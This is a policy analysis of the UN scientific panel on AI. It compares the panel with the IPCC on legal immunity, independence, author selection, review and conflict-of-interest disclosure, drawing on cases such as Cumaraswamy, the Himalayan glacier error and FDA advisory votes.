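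The International Court of Justice advised, by fourteen votes to one, that Cumaraswamy was immune. The magazine had identified him by his UN role, UN investigators like him regularly spoke to the press, and the Commission had extended his mandate after learning of the interview. The Court also advised that when the Secretary-General finds that an expert was acting for the UN, national courts may set the finding aside only "for the most compelling reasons". The UN had wanted the Secretary-General alone to decide, but the Court did not grant this.

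The Court held that Malaysia's government should have passed on the finding, and that its courts should have settled the question of immunity first. It ruled unanimously that Cumaraswamy should not have to pay any of the costs the Malaysian courts had imposed on him. In 1998 he had received bills for about $215,000. Malaysia, unlike Romania, had agreed to treat the Court's opinion as decisive.

For the UN AI Panel, this may be the more useful of the two precedents. If a member tells a journalist that a company's safety tests are worthless, the member could be sued for damages by a company far richer than any university. The Secretary-General could assert immunity if the member was speaking about the Panel's work. But immunity protects members only when they act in their Panel role. Ressa is probably covered when she explains the Panel's findings as its co-chair, but an article in Rappler,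 the news site she co-founded, is not. The Secretary-General must also waive immunity when it would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests.

Even an expert who wins may wait a long time for help. More than three years passed between the UN's first note to Malaysia and the Court's opinion, and Cumaraswamy faced lawsuits for most of that time. Some experts would choose milder words to avoid this, and no one else would know they had done so.

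### What the status leaves untouched

When UN Secretary-General António Guterres presented the 40 candidates, he said they would serve "independent of any government, company, or institution", according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI*. This accurately describes the role but cannot describe the people, because nearly all of them have an employer. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* describes membership as "non-remunerated", so members depend on someone other than the UN for their living.

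The 2002 regulations let experts on mission keep their ordinary jobs as long as the work is compatible with their UN role. They may not accept payment, gifts or honours for that role from a government or anyone else, so a member could not take a medal from a president who liked the Panel's report. But a university that disliked the report could still pass the member over for promotion, and a ministry could turn down the next grant application, without either having issued an instruction. The Convention protects experts from courts and police but does not cover hiring decisions, and the member would find it hard to prove that the report was the reason.

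Travel is only partly protected. The Convention gives experts on UN business help with visa applications and speedy travel, but this does little for an expert whose own government will not let them leave. Families have even less protection, since the text of Section 22 covers only the expert. In the Mazilu case, Judge Jens Evensen argued in a separate opinion that the protection must to a reasonable extent cover an expert's family, but the Court did not adopt this view.

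The government with the most power over a member may be that of the country where the member works, rather than the member's country of nationality. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists experts under Iran, Senegal, Latvia, Italy, and Saint Kitts and Nevis who work at American universities or companies. The United States voted against the Panel's appointment, and its government funds much of the research at American universities, though there is no sign that it has used this funding against anyone on the Panel. Still, an Iranian computer scientist in Pittsburgh may have more to fear from the American government than from the Iranian one, or may have to worry about both. The Mazilu opinion covers lawsuits and arrest in either country, but gives nobody a right to a grant or a residence permit.

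### Ukraine's objection to the Russian-nominated member

The clearest public challenge to a member's independence is still Ukraine's allegation, made on the day of the appointment, that Russia's nominee helped to manage a state-owned bank. The United Nations account of the meeting does not name the expert, but the only member the UN lists under Russia is Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank, which is majority-owned by the Russian state. His title there is for "Human-Centric AI", so he manages part of the bank's AI work rather than the bank itself. He also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics.

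None of this conflicts with serving in a personal capacity. Russia was entitled to nominate him, and experts on mission may have other jobs. Ukraine's concern was about what he might do, or feel unable to do, given who employs him. It did not allege that he had done anything wrong on the Panel, which had not yet met. Ukraine is also at war with Russia and has its own reasons to object.

Ties to the state cannot be enough to disqualify a member, because other members have them too. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Qinghua Lu works for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Few people would worry much about either of them, presumably because a Japanese or Australian scientist who annoys the government risks friction with officials or a lost contract, while a Russian one may risk much more. If so, Ukraine's objection is stronger as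 a point about Russia than about Neznamov. A member who lives under a government that punishes dissent has less real independence than others with the same legal status, however honest that member is.

Outsiders have little information with which to judge the case. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their independence, and members must keep doing so. But Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, point out that the report contained no declarations of individual members' interests. They wrote that the Panel was asking the public to take its independence on trust, though the omission was not evidence that anybody had captured it. Ukraine abstained because it could not vote against an individual name on the list.

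### Do independent members favour their own countries?

The best-known evidence of national bias among formally independent people comes from the International Court of Justice, which ruled for Mazilu and Cumaraswamy. Its judges must be impartial and take no instructions. In *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (2005), Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo analysed judges' votes in disputes between states and found that they sided with their own country about 90% of the time when it was a party. Those countries may sometimes have had a good case, but judges from elsewhere were much less likely to side with them.

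Judges also favoured countries about as rich as their own and, less clearly, countries with similar political systems. Military alliances seemed to matter little or not at all. Government instructions are hard to square with this pattern, since a foreign ministry would care more about its allies than about countries with a similar income. A shared outlook seems a more likely cause, and a ban on instructions cannot remove it.

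The 90% figure is weak evidence of how often a scientist on the UN AI Panel would side with their home country. A lawsuit between states has a winner and a loser, and each judge knows which result their government wants. The Court's rules even let a country with no judge on the bench appoint one for its case. Most findings about AI, by contrast, don't mention any country. The study is a better guide to what might happen if the Panel compared national AI policies, or judged the safety of a model that one country regards as its champion.

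The Clean Development Mechanism's board is a closer comparison, because it applied technical rules. Developers of projects such as wind farms in developing countries could sell credits for the emissions they avoided, but only if the board agreed that the reductions were real. Florens Flues, Axel Michaelowa and Katharina Michaelowa (2010) examined its decisions on roughly 250 methods for calculating reductions and 1,000 projects. The quality of a proposal affected the board's decision, but so did politics. Proposals did better when a country with a stake in them had a member on the board, even though members served in a personal capacity.

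This is only a correlation, and a country with a seat may have learned what the board was looking for. But if members did favour their own countries, technical criteria and a promise of independence are not enough to keep members impartial when a decision is worth money to someone at home. The UN AI Panel approves no projects and awards no credits, so its members have fewer benefits to offer their own countries. The temptation to favour them would be greater if governments began to base export controls or procurement on the panel's findings.

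Bias on the Panel would also be harder to detect than bias on a court or a board, because Panel members publish no individual votes. One member out of 40 could hardly get a false finding past the rest, but might well persuade them to soften or drop a true one, particularly in a group that looks for wording everybody can accept. Outsiders reading the report would not know what had been left out.

Members of the UN's human rights committees serve in a personal capacity, and they also stay out of the review when their committee examines their own country. This way, nobody has to judge whether a particular member could have been fair. The UN AI Panel could adopt the same rule for any passage about a member's own country. It would not need the Assembly's permission, because the governments left it to write its own procedures.

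## Scientific excellence: how experts are chosen and their work is checked

Experts who take no instructions can still be wrong, because they know too little about part of their subject or because nobody catches their mistakes before publication. The IPCC relies heavily on review to prevent this, with authors sending their drafts to outside experts and governments over about two years. The UN AI Panel has so far relied on selection. The UN chose its 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants, and the members published their first report without describing any outside review.

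### How the IPCC chooses its authors

A meeting of invited experts drafts the outline of an IPCC report. *Order of Scientific Assessment* describes this stage as largely closed to the wider community of climate scientists, because the experts come from the Bureau or from governments' nominations and many have worked on earlier reports. Governments then approve the outline, after which the secretariat gives them and observer organisations about three months to nominate authors.

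A scientist who wants to be an IPCC author normally applies to a national "focal point", often the environment ministry or the weather service. The focal point forwards only some of the applications (Tandon, 2025, *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*), so a ministry can leave out a scientist whose views it dislikes. But an observer organisation can nominate that person instead, and the Bureau can add people whose publications it knows. Observer organisations proved useful in 2025, when the US government ordered federal climate scientists to stop work on the IPCC and a group of American universities collected nominations instead. The United States still has 55 authors, down from 74 in the previous assessment but second only to the United Kingdom's 59. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration went from eight authors to one, who was about to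 retire.

Bureau members then pick a team for each chapter. The IPCC (2013) requires them to aim for a range of scientific views, a mix of newcomers and veterans, gender balance and geographical spread, with at least one author from a developing country and normally two or more. Afterwards they have to tell governments how far they met these aims.

For the seventh assessment, the Bureau selected a little over one in six of the nominees. Of the 664 people appointed, 51% come from developing countries or economies in transition, up from 44% in the sixth assessment, and 46% are women, up from 33%, according to IPCC figures. (The IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026) give 44% as the earlier share of women, probably by mistake, since that was the share from developing and transition countries.) Women make up 52% of those appointed to the volume on impacts, but only 43% for the physical science and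 42% for cutting emissions. Carbon Brief, which has tracked authorship since 1990, finds that the shares of women and of scientists at institutions in the global south have risen steadily, but both groups remain underrepresented.

Half of the new authors are citizens of countries in the global south, but Tandon finds that only 42% work there, which is still a record. Of the 59 authors at British institutions, 28 are citizens of other countries. The IPCC counts 15.7% of the authors, or about 104 people, in its Africa region, while Tandon finds about 70 working on the continent. Many of the others probably work in Europe or North America. IPCC scientists have told Carbon Brief that southern experts often find it easier to apply through a northern institution.

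### How the UN chose the AI Panel

Anyone could apply to join the UN AI Panel without a ministry's support. The UN ran an open call from 25 September to 31 October 2025, asking applicants for a completed form and a CV of up to three pages. Both had to be in English, which may have put off some good candidates. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. These bodies now supply staff for the Panel's secretariat.

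About one applicant in 65 made the Secretary-General's list of 40. According to the United Nations, the reviewers assessed all applicants on expertise, and discipline, geography, gender and nominations from member states also counted in the final choice. The UN's account gives no scores or weights, so outsiders can't tell how much expertise, if any, the UN gave up for balance.

The call for candidates also set a limit of two members per nationality or affiliation. IISD (2026), a think tank that follows UN negotiations, reports that China, Germany and the United States reached this limit. Princeton University and ETH Zurich also have two members each. But the nationality limit did not stop members from clustering in the United States. According to the United Nations list of members, at least seven work at American universities or companies, although only two of these are listed under the United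 States. Four of the eight African members hold university posts in Europe or North America, one of them in Luxembourg.

Most of the 40 members are computer scientists or engineers. The others include a physicist who studies radiation in space, a physician, a philosopher, a specialist in children's rights online and a journalist, Ressa. Only one member, Leslie Teo of Singapore, is listed as an economist, although the Panel has to judge hard economic questions, such as how AI will affect jobs.

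### Does balance cost expertise?

People who object to quotas argue that a panel should choose the best experts, wherever they come from. When the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, asked people about the IPCC in 2010, some complained that it appointed scientists from developing countries for political reasons even when those scientists lacked the competence to contribute.

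The objection is stronger for AI, where expertise is unusually concentrated. At the July press briefing, according to UN Transcripts, Ressa said American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. The private sector built 91% of the year's notable models. The United States and China account for 88% of the models but 10% of the Panel's members by nationality. No member lists OpenAI or Anthropic as an employer. A limit of two members per country may therefore exclude many of the people who know the most capable systems best.

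However, building a model takes different skills from judging the research on its effects. Engineers in San Francisco may know little about how their system performs in Amharic or in a rural clinic. The Panel's preliminary report discusses how poorly AI handles many languages, and it cites a paper on improving models' performance in African languages whose lead author, Tuka Alhanai, is a Panel member. A panel drawn only from leading developers might have missed such evidence. Including researchers who work on these questions does mean that members sometimes judge their own work, as IPCC authors also do. A narrow panel also risks losing its audience, as the early IPCC found in developing countries.

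The mathematics of shared errors gives some further support for balance. Suppose 40 experts estimate the same quantity, each with an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between any two experts' errors. By Clemen and Winkler's formula, the variance of their average is 0.5125. Replacing one of them with a less accurate person, whose error variance is 2 but whose errors are unrelated to everyone else's, lowers the variance of the average to about 0.489. The replacement would improve the average as long as the newcomer's error variance was below 40, the point at which their typical errors would be more than six times as large as everyone else's.

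That calculation overstates the benefit of quotas, because people of different nationalities can still make the same errors. Corbera, Calvet-Mir and colleagues (2016), in *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report*, studied the people who wrote the fifth assessment's volume on cutting emissions. American and British institutions dominated their training, and a small number of these contributors regularly wrote papers together. If the aim is to reduce shared errors, the UN's limit on affiliations may help as much as its limit on nationalities, and a limit on where members took their doctorates might help more.

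Panels also write text, and 39 correct paragraphs do not cancel out a mistake in another. If one author writes a passage on a subject that nobody else on the team knows well, that author's competence matters a great deal. Choosing experts partly for balance is therefore less risky when everyone works on the same question than when a few people write each chapter and the others trust them. The IPCC works mostly in the second way, so its review system matters more.

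### Drafts, reviewers and review editors

IPCC authors first send a full draft to outside experts, who normally have eight weeks to comment, and at least six unless governments decide otherwise. Anyone can register as a reviewer by declaring relevant expertise. The authors revise the draft and send it to both experts and governments, along with a draft of the summary for policymakers. After another revision, governments comment on the summary before they meet to approve it. According to IPCC dates, the first review of the sixth assessment's volume on cutting emissions began in January 2020, and the approval meeting ended in April 2022.

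The sixth assessment drew 206,478 comments (IPCC, 2024). The volume on physical science drew 78,007 of these, from 1,891 experts and 47 governments. That is about 333 comments for each of its 234 authors, who also assessed 14,000 publications. Authors must reply in writing to every comment on the first two drafts. Reviewers have to keep the drafts confidential, but the IPCC publishes them with the comments and replies once the report is finished, so anyone can look up how the authors dealt with an objection.

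Each chapter has two to four review editors, experts who did not write it, because authors might otherwise dismiss awkward comments. The review editors check that the authors have properly considered every substantive comment and that the text reflects genuine controversies, and they report in writing to the governments. They cannot overrule the authors, who remain responsible for the text, but the rules require authors to record scientifically valid views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus.

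Authors also have to state how sure they are, using a common vocabulary. They rate their confidence in a finding from "very low" to "very high", based on how strong the evidence is and how well the studies agree. Where they can estimate a probability, they use "likely" for at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. A minister can then tell a well-established finding from a plausible guess, if the authors have applied the terms correctly.

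The number of comments on a report is a poor measure of how well it has been checked, because reviewers choose what to read. They can send a thousand comments on a famous graph and leave another paragraph unread by any specialist. In 2007 the IPCC published a paragraph that no specialist reviewer had read. It now requires the leaders of each volume to seek reviews that cover the whole text.

### The Himalayan glacier error

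The chapter on Asia in the 2007 volume on impacts stated that glaciers in the Himalaya were receding faster than anywhere else and that, if the Earth kept warming at the current rate, they were very likely to disappear by 2035 "and perhaps sooner". The next sentence stated that their area would probably shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. These sentences contradict each other, since the second leaves 100,000 square kilometres of glaciers in 2035. The starting figure was also wrong, because the Himalaya had only about 33,000 square kilometres of glaciers.

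The chapter cited a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF, which had taken the date from a 1999 New Scientist article that relied on an interview with the Indian glaciologist Syed Hasnain. Hasnain had published no such forecast in a scientific journal and later called his remark speculative. Much of the chapter's wording closely matched another 1999 article, in the Indian magazine Down to Earth. The areas seem to have come from a 1996 report by the Russian glaciologist Vladimir Kotlyakov, who was writing about all glaciers outside the polar regions and gave the year as 2350. Somebody apparently swapped the digits and applied the forecast to the Himalaya.

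Cogley, Kargel and colleagues (2010) worked out most of this in *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation*, a letter to the journal Science. They calculated that the glaciers would have had to lose ice 25 times as fast after 1999 as in the previous four decades. The same part of the chapter had another mistake that checking the arithmetic could have revealed. A table gave the retreat of one Indian glacier as 135 metres a year, because somebody had divided 2,840 metres by 21 years instead of 121. The correct figure is about 23 metres a year.

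Two reviewers came close to identifying the problem. Hayley Fowler, a British hydrologist, pointed out that some large glaciers in the nearby Karakoram seemed to be growing, and suggested papers to read. The authors replied that they had been unable to get the papers but would consider them for the final version. Japan's government called the forecast a very important statement and asked how certain it was. The authors answered that they had made appropriate revisions, but they kept the date. The review editors should have pressed the authors on both points.

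Glacier specialists were working on the volume about physical science, which contained no such date, and nobody compared the two volumes closely enough. One of those specialists, the Austrian Georg Kaser, later said that he had warned colleagues about the error in 2006, too late to change the text. The forecast was also missing from the summary for policymakers, so government delegates never discussed it line by line.

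The IPCC's error about Himalayan glaciers came to light almost three years after publication. In November 2009 India's environment ministry released a paper by the geologist Vijay Kumar Raina, who found no sign that the glaciers were retreating abnormally fast. The IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". Meanwhile, the Canadian glaciologist Graham Cogley was tracing the IPCC's date for the glaciers' disappearance back through its sources, and journalists took up the story in December and January. On 20 January 2010 the IPCC's leaders conceded that the paragraph rested on poorly substantiated estimates and that the panel's standards of evidence had not been properly applied.

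One bad paragraph in a volume of nearly a thousand pages is not a high rate of error. When the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency checked the volume's regional conclusions in 2010, it found some mistakes and poorly explained claims but nothing that undermined the main findings. The episode reflects worse on the review process, because the error was large, the subject mattered to hundreds of millions of people downstream, and two reviewers had asked about the claim. The references allowed an outsider to find the mistake, but Pachauri's dismissal of a critic made the correction look reluctant.

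### The emails and the 2010 review

In November 2009, shortly before the glacier story broke, somebody hacked a server at the University of East Anglia in Britain and released more than a thousand emails by climate scientists, several of whom had written parts of IPCC reports. In one, Phil Jones, the head of the university's climate unit, wrote of keeping two papers out of the next IPCC report, but the report cited both. He had also asked a colleague to delete emails about the 2007 assessment. An independent inquiry led by Muir Russell, a former civil servant, concluded in July 2010 that the scientists' rigour and honesty were not in doubt, but that they had not been open enough. It found nothing that undermined the IPCC's conclusions.

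In March 2010 Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General asked the InterAcademy Council to review the IPCC's procedures. A committee of 12 under Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton, reported at the end of August. It judged the IPCC successful overall and thought that enforcing the existing review rules more strictly could minimise errors. It also criticised authors for expressing high confidence in some statements that had little evidence behind them. Hicks and Ward, who describe how the IPCC writes its reports, credit the review with several improvements. Governments adopted many of them in 2011, including revised procedures that the IPCC (2011) agreed in Kampala, but did not accept them all.

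| What the InterAcademy Council recommended | What the IPCC did |
|---|---|
| Strengthen review editors, so that authors deal properly with comments and controversies | Review editors must ensure this and report in writing, but authors keep the last word |
| Answer the most important comments in detail and skip purely editorial ones | Authors still answer every comment on the first two drafts |
| Enforce stricter rules on sources without peer review, and flag them in the text | Authors must check the quality of every source, but all sources go into one reference list |
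| Use the same scale of evidence and agreement in every volume | All volumes now follow common guidance |
| Bring outsiders onto a new executive committee | The IPCC created the committee but filled it with its own office-holders |
| Adopt a policy on conflicts of interest | The IPCC adopted one in 2011 |

The new rules on sources bar authors from relying on blogs, broadcast media or personal communications, and generally on newspapers or magazines. The rules would therefore have excluded the New Scientist article, but they would still have allowed the WWF report, because authors may cite reports by organisations if they check them, as they were already required to do in 2007.

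Two other rules address the failure more directly. Under the first, which follows the InterAcademy Council's advice almost word for word, the IPCC should now recruit experts from outside a region for a chapter about that region when they have essential knowledge. Under the second, authors and leaders of different volumes must cross-check passages on the same subject, a step that would probably have led a glaciologist from the physical science volume to remove the 2035 date within minutes.

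The IPCC also created a procedure for correcting errors. Anyone can report one to its secretariat. If the authors deny the mistake, the leaders of the volume appoint a small group to investigate. If that does not settle the matter, at least three experts who worked on neither the old assessment nor the current one examine the claim. Most of these steps have a deadline of two months. The procedure covers only mistakes that authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time, so nobody can use it to reopen a difference of interpretation.

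Authors may not have time to follow all these rules. According to a 2023 survey report on authors who worked on the sixth assessment's physical science volume, the climate literature had grown by more than 500% since the fourth assessment and the number of review comments by more than 260%, while author teams had grown far less. Following the InterAcademy Council's advice to skip editorial comments would have reduced their workload. The IPCC instead answers every comment, which makes it harder to accuse authors of ignoring critics but leaves them less time for the comments that matter.

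### A report written in a month and a half

The UN AI Panel had a very different timetable. Ressa told reporters that its members wrote the preliminary report in "about a month and a half". The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes about three months of work in all, from the first meeting in March, with more than 60 online meetings. The report has nearly 400 references and includes figures from as late as May.

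Members could check one another's drafts, but neither the report's account of how they wrote it nor its list of contributors mentions outside reviewers. Mila reports that several people from Bengio's institute contributed, but that is not the same as independent review. The report is instead presented as a foundation for later "wider consultation with external experts". Before the Panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had similarly suggested that the Panel's working groups publish preliminary drafts before final versions. Publishing early lets outsiders find mistakes, but governments had the report at the Global Dialogue within a week, before outsiders had much chance to look for any.

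The reference list shows signs of haste. A study of flattering chatbots is listed twice in a row. Two entries on language technology for African health care have different authors and titles but the same web address, so at least one of them must be wrong. Neither mistake means that a finding is false, and the IPCC's reports surely contain similar mistakes. But the IPCC's glacier error survived because nobody traced a reference to its source, and outside reviewers are the most likely to do that.

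The Panel also cites evidence that the IPCC would not accept, including many papers that had not been peer reviewed and posts on the company blogs of Google and others. This is hard to avoid in a field where developers often announce results on their own websites and journals take months to publish. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also led, doesn't require peer review either. Bommasani (2025) explains in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that the report's authors judge sources by their originality, impact and openness about methods and limitations. This relies more on the authors' own judgement, which makes outside review more valuable.

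Tucker and colleagues object that the Panel relies on developers' evidence for many of its claims about what AI can do, even though it warns against letting developers assess their own systems. They want the Panel to publish its method, state its confidence in each finding on a fixed scale and make its responses to expert feedback public, all of which the IPCC already does. The preliminary report does list seven areas where the evidence is too thin or uneven for confident conclusions, including AI's effects on jobs and its use by terrorists to make biological weapons. For the other findings, readers have no consistent way to tell how confident the Panel is.

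Copying the IPCC's whole procedure would not work. The Panel cites an estimate that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. The review of the IPCC's volume on cutting emissions took almost 27 months from start to approval. If the trend held for that long, AI could complete such tasks roughly 15 to 100 times as long by the time the report came out, and most of its findings on capabilities would be out of date.

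A shorter review is possible, though. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* page, the next annual report is due at the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, with consultations beforehand. The plans that the UN published in July do not mention formal rounds of review, review editors or published replies to comments. The two reports are ten months apart, and the IPCC's shortest normal expert review takes six weeks, so the Panel could fit in one round and still have time to revise. It would need to recruit people to oversee the review. The preliminary report covers seven domains, so if each were treated as a chapter, the IPCC's minimum of two review editors per chapter would require 14 experts who have had no part in writing the report.

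## Conflicts of interest: employers, funders and disclosure

Readers want to know who stood to gain from a report's choices of emphasis, such as which risks it puts first or whose figures it relies on, because these choices are harder to check than its calculations. With the UN AI Panel, suspicion falls mainly on the technology industry. Four of the 40 members work for large American technology companies, a fund built on a technology fortune helps pay the Panel's costs, and AI developers produced much of the evidence in its preliminary report. Members must disclose their conflicts of interest, but the Panel did not include the disclosures in that report.

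### Interests, biases and misconduct

An interest is a fact about a person's circumstances. A scientist who owns shares in an AI company has an interest because she gains if the company does well, even if she never thinks about the shares. A bias is a tendency in her judgement, and it need not involve money. For instance, she may favour a theory because she has spent 20 years on it. Misconduct means breaking a rule, for instance by concealing the shares or inventing data. If she declares the shares and judges the company fairly, she has an interest but no bias, and has not committed misconduct.

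Conflict-of-interest rules mostly deal with people's interests because outsiders can check what those are. The political theorist Dennis Thompson made this argument in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1993. He thought it fairer to set rules for situations than to accuse individuals, because nobody can reliably tell what led a researcher to a conclusion.

The IPCC's 2011 conflict-of-interest policy covers professional, financial and other interests that could significantly impair a person's objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. A firmly held opinion is not a conflict under the policy if the person has nothing to gain from it. The IPCC calls such an opinion a bias and tries to offset it by putting people with different views on the same team.

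In December 2009 the Sunday Telegraph suggested that the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, was profiting from posts with banks and energy companies. The accounting firm KPMG examined his finances and found that the fees had gone to the research institute he ran, and the newspaper apologised. The IPCC had no rules under which he could have declared the posts beforehand, and it adopted some only after the InterAcademy Council's review.

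### Disclosure, private and public

Under private disclosure, experts list their interests on a form that only a few people may read. IPCC authors, review editors and office-holders do this before they start work, and must report any changes. The leaders of each volume check the authors' forms, and a special committee checks the office-holders'. Anyone with a conflict must normally resolve it, for example by selling shares, in order to serve. The IPCC can make an exception for a person with unique knowledge, but must then publish the conflict and its reasons for the exception.

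People may disclose more, such as a spouse's job, on a confidential form than on a public one, but outsiders then have to trust whoever reads it. The IPCC's policy also does not cover contributing authors, who supply pieces of text, or the thousands of outside reviewers.

In 2010, two journalists reported in the BMJ, a medical journal, that scientists who had helped to write the World Health Organization's (WHO) advice on flu drugs had also done paid work for the drugs' manufacturers, and that WHO had never published these ties. WHO had also kept secret the names of the members of the committee that advised it on the 2009 swine flu pandemic. An independent review found no evidence of wrongdoing, but concluded that the secrecy had fed suspicion that WHO had something to hide.

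According to Tucker and colleagues, WHO now discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports. The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the EU, publishes its experts' forms in a searchable database. Former colleagues, journalists and rival companies can then notice omissions. But experts still fill in the forms themselves, and publishing the forms does not settle how to handle the interests they list. In 2012 the European Court of Auditors examined four EU agencies, including the medicines agency, and concluded that none of them managed conflicts of interest adequately.

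Disclosure can even make advice worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) ran an experiment in which people guessed the value of the coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it close up. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When the experimenters told the guessers about this incentive, the advisers raised their average suggestion from about $20 to about $24, and the guessers did not discount it enough to offset the increase. Advisers may have exaggerated because they expected the discount, as in Crawford and Sobel's model, or because they felt the guessers had been warned. Scientists on a panel have colleagues and a reputation to worry about, so the effect on them is probably smaller.

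### Recusal, exclusion and balance

A member who recuses herself stays on the panel but takes no part in a particular decision. Recusal works well when the question is narrow, such as whether to approve one company's drug.

Recusal would have helped the IPCC in May 2011, when it launched a report on renewable energy. The press release opened with the claim that renewables could supply close to 80% of the world's energy by mid-century. The figure came from the most optimistic of four scenarios examined in depth, out of 164 in all. Sven Teske of Greenpeace had helped to write that scenario and was also a lead author of the chapter that assessed it. The report listed his employer, so more disclosure would have changed little, but another author could have assessed the scenario instead.

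Exclusion keeps people with certain interests off the panel altogether. The European Medicines Agency bars current employees of drug companies, and people who own shares in them, from its scientific committees. It can still call them as expert witnesses, who answer questions and then leave. The International Agency for Research on Cancer similarly allows "invited specialists", who have important knowledge but also a conflict of interest, to share what they know with a working group but not to take part in the evaluation. Exclusion prevents some influence that recusal misses, such as a recused member talking informally with colleagues over dinner. But it does not catch people who hope to work for a company later, and the panel loses some expertise.

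A balanced author team includes people with opposing interests and biases, who can challenge one another. Of these remedies, only balance does much about opinions that don't come from a financial interest. It fails when nearly everyone qualified leans the same way, or when the member added for balance knows too little to argue back. A team also has to be balanced on the point in dispute. An oil geologist and an environmental campaigner balance each other on fossil fuels, but not on nuclear power if both oppose it.

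| Body | Who sees experts' interests | What can follow | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | The leaders of the volume or a committee, in confidence | Loss of the role if the conflict cannot be resolved; mixed teams to offset bias | Anything the readers of the form overlook or excuse |
| WHO | Officials, with disclosure ahead of meetings and reports | Limits on the expert's part in the work | Interests that officials judge irrelevant |
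| European Medicines Agency | Everyone, through a database | Restrictions on particular decisions; exclusion of company employees | False or incomplete forms, and knowledge that only companies have |
| UN AI Panel | The UN, as part of the nomination | Nothing specified in the resolution | Outsiders cannot tell |

### What financial ties do to votes and research

The best evidence on whether ties to companies affect experts' judgement comes from medicine. Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration declare their interests and vote in public on whether to approve drugs. Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, studied nearly 1,400 of them from 1997 to 2011. Advisers whose only financial tie was to the company behind a drug had 1.49 times the odds of voting for the drug that advisers with no ties had. For those who sat on an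 advisory board for that company alone, the odds were 4.97 times those of advisers with no ties. If advisers with no ties voted for a drug half the time, these ratios would mean that the other two groups did so 60% and 83% of the time.

Advisers with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such tendency. The competing companies' influence may cancel out, or perhaps every company wants to hire the most respected experts, who are also the hardest to sway. If the first explanation is right, a rule that counts only the number of ties would wrongly penalise advisers whose ties offset one another.

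Pham-Kanter's study cannot show that the ties caused the votes, because a company is likely to invite people onto its board who already think well of its products. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) looked at 221 drug advisory meetings, and at 73% of them at least one participant had declared a conflict. Excluding the votes of everyone with a conflict would not have changed the majority's verdict at any meeting where they could test this. But on a panel that drafts by consensus, one persuasive member may have more influence than a single voter has on a committee.

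Company money seems to affect research as well. In 2017 Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* by Andreas Lundh, Joel Lexchin and colleagues. The review covered 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on effectiveness and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. If 60 in every 100 of the other studies reported favourable results on effectiveness, about 76 in every 100 company-sponsored studies would.

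The company-sponsored studies did no worse on the usual tests of quality, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. Their more favorable results may come from choices that these tests don't capture, such as comparing a new drug with too weak a dose of an old one. Companies may also pay for trials mainly when they expect a treatment to work, so part of the difference may not be bias. Either way, checking only whether each study followed good methods will not remove the difference.

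### Industry money in AI research

AI does not seem to have an equivalent of the Cochrane review. One would be difficult to produce because developers do much of the research on their own systems and outsiders often cannot repeat it, which leaves few independent studies for comparison.

It is easier to study which topics companies research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Ilan Strauss, Isobel Moure and colleagues (2025), compared papers from five leading AI companies and six American universities. Of 9,439 papers on generative AI, 1,178 dealt with safety and reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on testing models and shaping their behaviour before release, and gave less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. Both the companies and the universities had left large gaps in research on addictive features and on AI in health care and finance.

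None of this shows that any company's findings are false. But the UN AI Panel synthesises existing research, so it cannot draw on studies that nobody has done. Tucker and colleagues complain that the preliminary report puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and treats the everyday harms of existing systems in much less depth. They note that this emphasis resembles the research agendas of some of the Panel's most prominent members, though they say they do not doubt those members' integrity. The emphasis could also partly reflect what companies choose to study.

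Self-reported disclosure also works poorly in the neighbouring field of social media research. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) used public records to look for industry ties behind papers in leading journals. Half of the papers had such ties, through earlier funding, collaboration or employment, and most of the ties were not disclosed in the papers. Public records can therefore reveal ties that disclosure forms miss, and anyone with a search engine could check 40 named people in the same way.

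AI research has also had a disclosure failure, over FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI paid the research group Epoch AI to create it and had access to most of the problems and answers. Epoch made this public only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known. Epoch later admitted it should have been more open. The Panel's preliminary report uses FrontierMath as one of three measures of progress. Top scores have since risen from 19% to 88%, so the progress is not in doubt, but a careful report would tell readers who paid for the test.

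### The disclosure duty in the Panel's resolution

In paragraph 2 of its resolution, the UN General Assembly requires "full disclosure of all conflicts of interest" from candidates and members. The resolution does not name anyone to review the disclosures, require the UN to publish them, or provide for recusal. The Assembly evidently did consider publicity, since paragraph 11 calls for donations to the Panel to be public "in the interest of full transparency".

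Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that governments widely agreed on protecting the UN AI Panel from big technology companies. At the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of all member states decides the policy on conflicts of interest. On the UN AI Panel, the people covered by the rules will set them unless the Assembly returns to the subject.
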